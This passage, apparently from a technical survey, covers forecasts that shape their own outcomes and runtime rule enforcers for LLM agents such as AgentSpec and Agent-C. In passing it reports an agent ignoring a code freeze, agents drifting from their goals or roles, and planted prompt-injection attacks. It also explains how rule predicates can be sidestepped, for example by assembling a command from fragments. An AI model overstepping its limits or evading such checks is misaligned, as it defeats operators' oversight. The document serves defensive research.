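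Counting the customers turned away would solve the shop's problem but not the airline's. In a variant by Kleywegt and colleagues, the airline also observes everyone who arrives after the flight is full. Its count of full-fare demand still depends on how many seats it reserved, because it leaves out flexible customers who have already bought a cheap ticket. The forecaster therefore has to model what customers would have done if the airline had reserved a different number of seats. The full analysis, *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006), gives conditions under which the spiral occurs but doesn't estimate how much real airlines have lost to it.

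### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a general theory of forecasts that influence what they forecast. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers in a prediction model. When people act on its predictions, they produce data with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model. The loss measures how badly a model predicts an example. Write $L(\theta,\varphi)$ for the average loss of a model $\varphi$ on the data that the model $\theta$ has brought about. Retraining means choosing the next model to fit the data that the current one has brought about:

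$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; L(\theta_t,\varphi).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself bring about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; L(\theta_{PS},\varphi), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; L(\varphi,\varphi).$$

These can be different models. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formula also fits the bank example. Suppose the bank predicts that a share $0.5 + \theta$ of a group of borrowers will default, and its interest rates cause a share $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25\,\theta$ to default. A model fitted without accounting for its influence has $\theta = 0.2$ and predicts 70%, but 75% default. The bank retrains and predicts 75%, and 76.25% default. Further retraining leads to the stable model, where the prediction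 and the outcome are both about 76.7%.

The optimal model predicts that 90% of borrowers will default, and 80% do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179), because outcomes are easier to predict when a larger majority defaults. The model with the lowest error therefore exaggerates the risk and pushes more borrowers into default. Stability and optimality don't measure whether the outcome is good for anyone.

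Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. For any two models, the distance between $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
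- $\beta$, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- $\gamma$, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around any point. The larger it is, the more firmly the data determine the best model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining satisfies

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{PS}\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\;\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\|.$$

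So $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is an upper bound on the loop gain, and retraining converges to a single stable model when $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. If the forecast is a single number and the loss is squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

The shop without a margin just misses this condition. Lowering the forecast by one unit lowers sales by one unit, so $\varepsilon = 1$, and retraining leaves the forecast where it started. Every forecast from 0 to 100 is both stable and optimal, because its error is zero. If the adviser predicted no sales, the buyer would stock nothing and the forecast would be correct. With the 10% margin, $\varepsilon$ is 1.1, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the gain above 1 pushes the forecast away from the wrong values until it reaches real demand.

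When the condition fails, retraining can also swing back and forth. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A navigation service that sends all its users to the quieter of two roads could behave like this.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. For example, schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a pupil gets help. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by picking at random among the models from successive rounds of a suitable learning method. They prove that such a mixture becomes stable however people react, meaning that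 no single model would have fitted the resulting data better on average. That rules out a runaway series of updates, but not a stable forecast like the shop's 80.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks when retraining finds something real. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part $s$ that doesn't depend on the model and a part $b f_t$ that is proportional to the current prediction $f_t$. On a video site, $s$ might reflect a video's quality, while $b$ measures how much longer people watch because the site displays it prominently. If the training also penalises large predictions with weight $\delta$, each round gives

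$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The gain is $b/(1+\delta)$. With $b = 1.5$ and no penalty, predictions would grow without limit. A penalty of $\delta = 1$ reduces the gain to 0.75, and predictions settle at $2s$, twice the stable part. They still rank the videos correctly as long as $b$ is the same for all of them. When the shop sells out every week, its sales equal its stock, so $s = 0$ and $b = 1$. The method then has no stable part to find, and retraining can't recover demand because the records don't contain it.

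### Patients whose outcomes confirm the forecast

Many hospital prediction models are strictly advisory, because a doctor decides on the treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to spare some end-stage cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

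Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, when the hospital treated everyone, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but without it survival in the second drops to 20%. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. When the hospital stops treating the second group, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because half as many patients in that group survive, which widens the difference in survival between the groups.

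Comparing predicted and actual survival rates would reveal the change, since the model predicted 40% for the second group and only 20% survived. But hospitals often respond to such a gap by retraining the model, which then predicts 20% and looks correct again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted rates match the actual ones both before and after its introduction, then in every group either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

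A useful model can seem to be failing because people act on its warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which often prevent the fall, so the model seems to exaggerate the risk. If the hospital withdraws the model for inaccuracy, it loses a working warning, but if it retrains the model on the new records, the model may learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless.

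The same article illustrates the opposite loop. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its scarce machines for oxygenating blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without the treatment and die, and the retrained model gives the next ones a 0% chance. Even if the machines improved enough to save such patients, the records would never show it.

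These cases are hypothetical, but a simulation gives a sense of scale. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated how models affect one another, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two American hospital systems. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the loss means more false alarms. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using a kidney injury model. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors would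 respond.

Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected, much as PowerLens separates its own changes from the user's. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer randomised trials that compare how patients fare in hospital units that use the model and units that don't. They also recommend models that predict what would happen under a specific treatment. These models need either a trial or strong assumptions about why past patients got the treatment they did. For the shop, such a model would predict how many items would sell if the shelf were never empty.

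None of these clinical studies used a language model, but the loop depends on how closely people follow the advice and whether the result comes back as data, not on how the software makes its forecast. A language model could strengthen the loop by explaining its advice persuasively, or weaken it by mentioning what the records leave out.

### Tools or agents

People have long disagreed about whether developers should prefer systems that only advise. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI. His model was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A more capable tool would likewise calculate which action best serves a goal and explain the likely consequences and alternatives, without taking the action itself.

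Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a Scientist AI with no goals of its own in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest it could also serve as a guardrail for AI systems that act, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the probability is too high.

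The essayist Gwern Branwen argued against relying on advisory-only limits in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), because a system that must wait for a person is slower and costs more to use, so competitors who let their systems act will tend to win. He also expected acting systems to become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend their computing time.

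Usage data from Anthropic support the economic half of his argument. By mid-2026, 62% of users of its coding agent had bypassed the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Business users of the automatic mode delivered about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose it may have been more productive anyway. Even users who start with a veto are drawn towards giving the agent more autonomy. A veto still has some value, and a hospital or a bank can require one where a programmer in a hurry would not.

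His argument about learning applies less to advisory-only systems. Such a system can still choose which records to query and which calculations to run, since neither changes the state, but it can't experiment on the world. The shop needs such an experiment because only extra stock reveals the missing demand. The system could recommend one, but the buyer would have to agree to pay for ten units that may not sell.

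Karnofsky's argument also has a weakness. A driver can judge a suggested route because she knows roughly where she is going, but the testers asked to approve dangerous commands could read them and mostly didn't stop them. A system without goals can also still create a feedback loop. The survival model in the radiotherapy case is only a formula, yet it changed who lived because doctors believed it.

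## How does a customisable runtime rule work?

An operator can forbid some of an agent's actions and allow the rest. In the shop, a program could block the purchasing agent from writing to the sales column but still let it place orders. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules and an enforcer that applies them while the agent runs.

### Why operators write their own rules

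Whether an action is acceptable often depends on where the agent is used. Wang and colleagues mention an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself. A hospital that requires strict human oversight might forbid this, while a research laboratory might allow it to speed up its trials. An agent's developer can't decide this for every customer, so Wang and colleagues want each user or organisation to set its own rules.

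An operator could put the rules in the agent's instructions, but the agent may ignore them, as one did with the code freeze at SaaStr. One reason, according to a Microsoft post on runtime governance, is that instructions reach the model in the same stream of text as user messages, tool results and possibly an attacker's words. Microsoft's customers had responded by adding checks to their own programs. These checks can bind the agent, but they are hard to audit and reuse when they are scattered through application code. AgentSpec keeps the rules separate from the agent's program so that a person can read them on their own, but somebody still has to write the conditions in a rule as small Python functions.

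### The parts of a rule

The main example in the paper is a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and regularly receives money, so the agent should make the transfer without asking. On another occasion, though, the agent might pick a new employee who is also called Bob. The following rule makes the agent ask first when the recipient isn't family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
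trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a planned use of the transfer tool. AgentSpec has three general triggers, and operators can add their own, such as a red light for a self-driving car.

- `before_action` occurs when the agent has chosen an action but nothing has carried it out yet.
- `state_change` occurs when the current state differs from the previous one. "State" here means what the agent has gathered from its latest observation. If another program empties an account and the agent hasn't looked, this event doesn't occur.
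- `agent_finish` occurs when the agent ends its task.

The check consists of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. An exclamation mark reverses the answer. Write $u$ for the user's request, $\tau_i$ for the trace up to step $i$, including any action the agent has planned, and $P_r$ for the set of conditions in rule $r$. When its trigger occurs, the rule fires if and only if

$$p(u, \tau_i) = \text{true} \quad \text{for every } p \in P_r.$$

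A rule fires only when all its predicates are true. A rule with no predicates fires every time its trigger occurs. To stop an action when either of two conditions holds, the operator has to write two rules.

Each added condition makes a rule fire less often, including in cases where it should. If two predicates each recognise 90% of the dangerous cases and their misses are independent, a rule that requires both fires in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of those cases. For example, one rule for coding agents requires the user to inspect any program that fetches content from an untrusted website and also writes that content out. A program that fetched harmful code and ran it without printing or saving anything would meet only the first condition, so the rule would not fire.

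The last part of a rule is the response. A rule can list several, which the enforcer applies in order.

| Response | What the enforcer does | How the trace continues |
|---|---|---|
| `stop` | Replaces the planned action with one that ends the task | It ends |
| `user_inspection` | Asks the user whether to go on | With the planned action if the user agrees, otherwise it ends |
| `invoke_action` | Carries out an action that the operator chose in advance | From the result of that action |
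| `llm_self_examine` | Tells the model that it has broken the rule and has it plan a correction | With the model's corrective action |

The last response leaves the decision with the model that has just made the mistake. The formal definition also doesn't mention checking the corrective action before the agent carries it out, although the paper describes the enforcer as re-evaluating after every action. For a payment, an operator would want the check beforehand.

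### One transfer, step by step

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. LangChain repeatedly calls one function, `iter_next_step`, which gets the model's next action, executes it and returns the observation. AgentSpec intercepts this function before an action, after its observation, and when the agent finishes. It doesn't change the model or the agent's logic.

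Suppose the trace so far, $\tau_i$, ends in the state $s_i$, and the model now plans to transfer $100 to Bob. At this point the transfer is only text, and no money has moved. The enforcer finds that the planned action matches the trigger and runs the predicate. If Bob is the son, `is_to_family_member` returns true, the exclamation mark turns this into false, and the rule doesn't fire. LangChain passes the action to the payment tool, and the trace grows by one step:

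$$\tau_i \xrightarrow{\text{Transfer}} s_{i+1}.$$

If Bob is the new employee, the predicate returns false and the condition is true. The rule fires, and the agent waits for the user. If the user agrees, the trace continues as above. If the user refuses, the enforcer puts the action that ends the task, $a_f$, in place of the transfer:

$$\tau_i \xrightarrow{a_f} s_i.$$

The balance of the account is the same as before.

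The rule works only if its predicate can distinguish between the two Bobs. If the predicate compares the first name with a list of relatives, both pass, and the rule fails in the case that prompted it. The predicate would need to check an unambiguous identifier, such as an account number.

The operator also has to decide who may change the list. Suppose the predicate looks up relatives in a contacts file that the agent maintains. If the agent mistakenly files the new employee under "family", the enforcer will later let the payment through. The enforcer is then part of the feedback loop it was supposed to guard. To prevent this, the operator can keep the list where the agent can't edit it.

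The rule doesn't limit repeats either. If the agent retries a payment to the son after a lost confirmation, the second transfer also passes. To catch the duplicate, a predicate would have to search the earlier steps of the trace for the same payment.

### Tests on code, household robots and cars

Wang and colleagues gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as adding a destructive command to the administrator's start-up file. The agent ran no code in response to 328 of them. For the other 422, it planned to run a program, which the enforcer checked first. The researchers then acted as the user and let a flagged program run if they judged it harmless.

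| What happened to the planned program | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged and stopped | 275 |
| Flagged, then allowed as harmless | 58 |
| Not flagged, in two categories where the named flaw never appeared | 58 |
| Not flagged, in other categories | 31 |
| Total | 422 |

The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs, or 79%. The abstract's claim that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases probably excludes two categories, one for programs that lack a default case and one for lists with a duplicate key. The agent wrote 58 programs in these categories, but on inspection none contained the relevant flaw, so the rules had nothing to flag. Excluding those 58 programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%.

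That figure counts every flagged program, including some that were harmless. In four categories, the researchers allowed every program that the rules had flagged. One was unsafe deserialisation, which means unpacking stored data in a way that can run hidden commands, but its 24 programs only unpacked a fixed object and printed it. Without the harmless programs, 275 of 306 were stopped, or 90%, if all 31 unflagged programs were dangerous. Of those 31, 22 were in the side-channel vulnerabilities category, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

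The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. They mention setting aside a tenth of the data for developing rules, but the remaining cases belong to the same categories. The result therefore shows that someone who knows a hazard can usually write a rule for it, but not how many unforeseen hazards the rules would catch. All 750 instructions were risky, so the test also doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

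The household-robot test included harmless tasks as well as 250 hazardous cases. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category, and was most likely to carry out those that involved breaking or dropping things. With 12 rules, it carried out none. One rule about pouring covered 96 of the hazardous cases. Before the robot pours, a predicate checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the enforcer stops the robot from emptying a mug over a laptop.

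An enforcer that blocked everything would also reach zero, so success on the safe tasks matters as much. That fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the agent lost about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. This loss is probably acceptable for a kitchen robot, but it may not be for an operator whose agent handles thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one.

The driving test used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in eight situations in which it had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or become stuck. With six rules, Apollo passed in all eight. The rules set driving parameters as well as forbidding actions. For example, when a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, one rule sets the following distance to 10 metres and the overtaking distance to 20. Wang and colleagues took both the rules and the situations from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing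 faulty driving behaviour. The test therefore shows that AgentSpec can express known repairs, but provides little evidence of how well AgentSpec controls a language model.

The checks take almost no time. Evaluating the predicates took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robot, whose runs averaged 9.8 seconds. Asking a user or the model adds however long the answer takes.

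### Rules written by a language model

Writing 25 rules by hand takes expertise, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write them. They gave the model a description of the agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the coding agent and the robot, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest.

The model's rules for code caught 87.26% of the risky cases, and the handwritten ones flagged 79%, but the figures probably aren't directly comparable because they have different bases. The 87.26% is 589 of the 675 cases left after removing the examples, not a share of the programs an agent chose to run. Some misses came from rules that stuck too closely to the examples. For instance, a rule against deleting important configuration files might recognise only the files and folders named in the examples.

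On the road, the model's rules prevented five of the eight failures. Two of the other three involved traffic lights, and the model failed to specify what the car should do. In the third, it had to limit the speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain but applied the limit only to the fast lane. Some of the successful rules were also crude. For example, the rule for avoiding collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres.

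The results for the robot are harder to read, because the abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, and these labels appear to be swapped. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules catch, and precision is the share of alarms that are justified:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{dangerous cases caught}}{\text{all dangerous cases}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{dangerous cases caught}}{\text{all alarms}}.$$

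The body of the paper describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules stepped in, which is recall. It fits 215 of the 225 risky cases in the test. The paper then uses the harmless tasks to calculate the other figure, 70.96%, and these are needed for precision but not for recall. That figure would fit 215 justified alarms and 88 false ones.

The difference matters a lot to an operator. As labelled, the figures in the abstract describe rules that miss 29% of the dangers and rarely interrupt harmless work. If the labels for precision and recall are swapped, the rules miss about 4% of the dangers, and 29% of their alarms are false. The second reading also fits an error reported in the paper, in which the model turned a vague request to avoid unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The abstract of the version published at a software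 engineering conference, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026), gives the same figures with the same labels.

### How an expert approves a rule

Wang and colleagues intend users to review model-written rules before the rules take effect, but don't describe how. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, built a review procedure at Google Cloud and applied it to an agent that processes invoices. Their rules correct the agent's output after it has made a decision, whereas AgentSpec intervenes before an action. The rules' conditions are similar to AgentSpec's. They can compare fields using 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" or "is greater than", and a rule applies only if all its conditions hold.

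Suppose the agent rejects an invoice because a work authorisation form is missing, but this supplier doesn't need one. An accountant opens the case and explains the mistake in ordinary language. A language model turns the explanation into a proposed rule, and a program then tests the proposal in three steps:

1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It applies the conditions to the invoice in question. If they don't match, the language model has to broaden them.
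3. It applies the conditions to a sample of past cases. If the rule also matches invoices that it shouldn't, the language model has to narrow it, for instance by adding the supplier's name or a range of amounts.

The program repeats this up to three times. If unwanted matches remain, it shows the accountant the rule with a warning. No rule takes effect until the accountant approves it. The language model can't skip the tests because they are in program code, not in its prompt.

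The third step would probably have caught the ban on pouring, since the rule would have matched the task of watering a plant. The procedure might not have caught the faulty traffic-light rules, because it only checks which cases a rule matches, and the expert has to judge whether the response is right. The tests also cover only a sample of past cases, so a rule can still affect an unusual invoice that nobody has seen yet.

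The expert makes one decision per rule instead of approving every action, and can see which past cases the rule would have changed. People may take such decisions more seriously, as Anthropic's users seem to do with whole plans, but Omran and colleagues don't test this. They describe a working program for one type of business and don't report how accurate the approved rules are or how many bad rules the experts approved.

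### Revising rules from experience

Rules can also go out of date when the operator adds a tool or changes the model. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start with rules that experts wrote for AgentSpec and revise them automatically, using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In each round, a program collects the safe traces that the rules flag and the unsafe ones that they miss. It then looks for predicates that are common in one group and rare in the other, and uses them to propose changes. A rule that blocks all destructive file commands might gain an exception:

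$$\text{fires}(e) = \text{destructive\_os\_inst}(e) \land \lnot\, \text{is\_temp\_file}(e).$$

The program keeps the best change if it improves the overall score, and otherwise stops. On 291 traces, the revised rules reached an F1 score of 0.98 for coding agents and 0.93 for robots. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. False alarms fell by up to 94%. The program scores proposed changes on the same labelled traces it learns from, although the paper reports that the rules work on unseen tasks. It can only combine existing predicates, between 16 and 24 for each type of agent, so no revision will catch a hazard that none of them describes.

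Ma and colleagues envisage learning from labels given by users who approve or reject an agent's requests, but this creates another way for mistakes to return. If an operator's staff approve dangerous commands as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the program will treat many correct alarms as false and add exceptions for them, and the weakened rules will stop fewer dangerous commands. An operator who adopts the method would therefore want somebody to check the labels, or at least each new exception.

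### What a predicate misses

A predicate checks for a sign of danger that the operator could put into code, rather than for the danger itself. For a coding agent, this sign is often a piece of text. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the program for a command such as `os.system("rm")`. But a Python program can delete a file in several other ways, assemble the command from fragments, or start a second program that contains it. The list of forbidden command patterns in the database study by Kaya and colleagues had similar gaps. For the website rule, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing data through the program would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check good enough as a first safeguard.

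The shop's rule has the same weakness. A predicate that looks for the name of the sales column in the agent's database commands would miss a write made through a stored procedure, which is a small program kept inside the database. Removing the agent's permission to write to that column would be more reliable, because the database applies that limit to the write itself, however the command is worded.

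A predicate that relies on a list makes different errors depending on the kind of list. A list of forbidden items lets through any danger that nobody thought to include, like the configuration files missing from the model's rule. With a list of allowed items, the predicate blocks harmless actions if the items they involve were left out. If the robot's list of things that may get wet contains houseplants but not the sink, the robot can't empty a mug into the sink. An allowed item can also become dangerous because of its condition. One model-written rule for the stove didn't cover the case of a kettle full of wine, which is unsafe to heat.

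A list also ties a rule to the setting it was written for. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* applied AgentSpec-style rules to several groups of tasks, including banking and travel, in which attackers had planted instructions.

This 2026 paper built rules for each group from a set of guarded tools and a list of approved recipients. The rules caught essentially every attack that led to a forbidden action in their own group, but almost nothing in the other groups, because the tools and recipients had different names. The paper promotes a rival method, a detector trained on the model's internal activity, which recognised 85–96% of attacks in a group it hadn't been trained on, but the rules' failure on other groups still follows from how such rules work. An organisation that wants rules suited to its own risks has to write and maintain its own lists.

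Some failures have no obvious sign in the text of an action. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded runs through three AgentSpec rules, which covered file deletion, sending data to outside servers and access to system files. The agents in those runs failed in other ways, such as gradually rewriting their goal or drifting out of their role, which an agent can do without deleting a file or contacting a server.

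One way to get closer to the meaning of an action is to start from the user's request. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan) automatically derives a separate specification for each task and checks the agent's actions against it. For the transfer, such a specification might allow one payment of $100 and nothing else, which would also stop an accidental repeat. But it couldn't identify the right Bob if the request was ambiguous.

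Another way to write a rule is to state the condition in ordinary language and let a model judge it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses checks such as whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. After each relevant step, the agent inspects the files and decides whether this has happened. If it has, the agent follows instructions for limiting and repairing the damage, then writes a new rule to block similar plans. In tests on three types of agent, *AIR* detected more than 90% of incidents. Such a check doesn't depend on which command copied the file. But it comes after the action, which is too late for an irreversible payment. The agent that made the mistake also judges whether there was one. Its inspection tools give it fresh evidence, but it reads that evidence in a context that still contains its earlier errors.

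## What can runtime rules express and guarantee?

Suppose one rule requires a support agent to verify a customer's identity before it pays a refund, and another requires it to eventually close every case it opens. An enforcer can guarantee the first rule by refusing refunds until the agent has verified the customer. It can't guarantee the second by refusing actions, because the agent breaks that rule by failing to act.

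### What refusal can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a program can enforce if it only watches another program's steps and stops it before a forbidden one. The enforcer's decisions can depend only on what has happened so far, not on what the other program will do later or might have done instead.

Every rule that it can enforce is a safety property, meaning a rule that something bad never happens. Let $P$ be the set of executions that obey the rule. If an execution $\sigma$ breaks a safety property, there is a step $i$ after which nothing can put it right:

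$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{1..i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

Here $\sigma_{1..i}$ is the first $i$ steps and $\tau$ is any continuation. A refund to an unverified customer breaks the first rule at the moment of payment, and verifying the customer afterwards doesn't change that. The enforcer can therefore prevent the violation by refusing the payment. The refund rule is an example of history-based access control, which Basin et al. (2012) place in this class.

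The case rule is a liveness property. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), define this as a rule that any finite execution $\sigma$ can still come to satisfy:

$$\forall \sigma\;\exists \tau:\; \sigma\,\tau \in P.$$

The agent could still close every open case, however many there are, so the enforcer never reaches a step it should refuse. Stopping the agent would ensure that the cases stay open.

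Adding a deadline can turn a rule into a safety property, but doesn't guarantee that the rule can be enforced. In Schneider's example of a shared resource, "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is a safety property, while "nobody waits for ever" is not. Similarly, a rule to close each case within 30 days is violated at a definite moment. But Schneider notes that some safety properties have no enforcer, and here the enforcer can't stop the thirtieth day from passing. The enforcer can instead refuse a different action, such as opening new cases while an old one is overdue.

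Some rules concern more than one execution. Whether a reply leaks another customer's data depends partly on what the agent would have written if that data had been different, and an enforcer can observe only what the agent did write. According to Schneider, enforcers that are supposed to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule. In one of his examples, a program may not send any message after reading a file. This rule would stop the leak, but it would also stop a support agent from answering any customer whose file it had opened.

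When several enforcers watch the same program and refuse actions that break their rules, together they enforce all the rules, because refusing one more action never breaks a safety property. For the same reason, an enforcer that refuses everything obeys every such rule. Ligatti and colleagues therefore require an enforcer to be both sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that executions that already obeyed the rule keep their meaning.

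### Adding actions and holding them back

*Edit automata* describes enforcers that can stop a program, suppress single actions, and insert new ones. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, besides safety properties, such an enforcer can enforce some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

For the case rule, the enforcer could insert the missing action by closing any open case itself. This satisfies the rule as written but doesn't help a customer whose complaint is still unsolved. Insertion works best when the missing action is right regardless of what the agent has found out, such as releasing a locked file. The enforcer could instead hand an open support case to a person.

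Delaying actions is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program. Suppose the enforcer holds a refund until the agent has written to the customer, and then releases both. If the agent gets no result in the meantime, it may try the refund again. If the enforcer sends it a success message, the agent's context will show a payment that hasn't happened. Refusing the refund and giving the reason avoids both problems and lets the agent verify the customer and try again.

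### What a rule can look at

An enforcer can only apply a rule if it has the necessary information. A refund rule might use:

- the call alone, for example to refuse any refund above $42;
- the trace so far, to find out whether the agent has verified anybody;
- the state of the tools, to find out whether the order belongs to the person it verified;
- the origin of the data, to find out whether the account number came from the company's records or from the text of an email.

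Suppose a customer proves who she is and then asks for a refund on her neighbour's order. The amount is normal and the trace contains a successful verification, so only the order database can show that the order isn't hers.

### Agent-C checks a call before the model finishes with it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which has a rule language for the order of tool calls. Its predicates include `Before`, `After` and `Seq` (one call followed by another), as well as `Forall` and `Exists`. The system translates each rule into first-order logic. Let $T_t$ be the tool that the agent calls at step $t$, $x_t$ the order or case that the call concerns, and $y_t$ the output. The refund rule becomes

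$$\forall t:\; T_t=\text{refund} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t'<t:\; T_{t'}=\text{verify} \,\land\, y_{t'}=\text{owner}(x_t).$$

The function "owner" looks up the order in the shop's database, which would catch the customer with her neighbour's order. The developers of a tool supply such functions, which may read the state but not change it. The case rule looks similar:

$$\forall t:\; T_t=\text{open} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t'>t:\; T_{t'}=\text{close} \,\land\, x_{t'}=x_t.$$

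The important difference is that $t'$ now comes after $t$.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In effect, the solver checks whether the trace could still continue in a way that obeys every rule. Agent-C doesn't require every possible continuation to obey the rules, because an agent could always break a rule later.

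Suppose the agent proposes a refund for order 17 without having verified anyone. The earlier steps are fixed, so no continuation can add a verification before the refund. The solver finds no solution, and Agent-C discards the call. If the agent instead proposes opening a case, the solver finds a solution in which the agent closes it later, so Agent-C allows the call. The published algorithm allows a call only if the solver finds a solution, so it also refuses a call if the solver runs out of time.

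With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the beginning of the rejected call and have the model write another. This requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which commercial providers don't fully release. For Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C therefore discards the answer and prompts the model again. If several attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message to the context. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks when Agent-C could go back to the start of the call and 36.5% when it had to prompt again. Qwen3-8B obeyed the rules in both cases.

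Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C allows, the trace can still satisfy the rules, and that every session that ends normally has satisfied them. For the case rule, this doesn't guarantee that every case is closed. If the model ends a session with a case still open, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error, and the second proof doesn't cover it. An operator can find these unfinished sessions, but their cases stay open.

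The tests used τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customer. DynaGuard, one of the alternatives, is a language model that judges each call against a written policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules, followed by the percentage it completed while obeying them.

| Agent and guard | Shop: obeyed / completed | Airline: obeyed / completed |
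|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7 / 25.5 | 35.3 / 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 / 9.6 | 69.4 / 17.0 |
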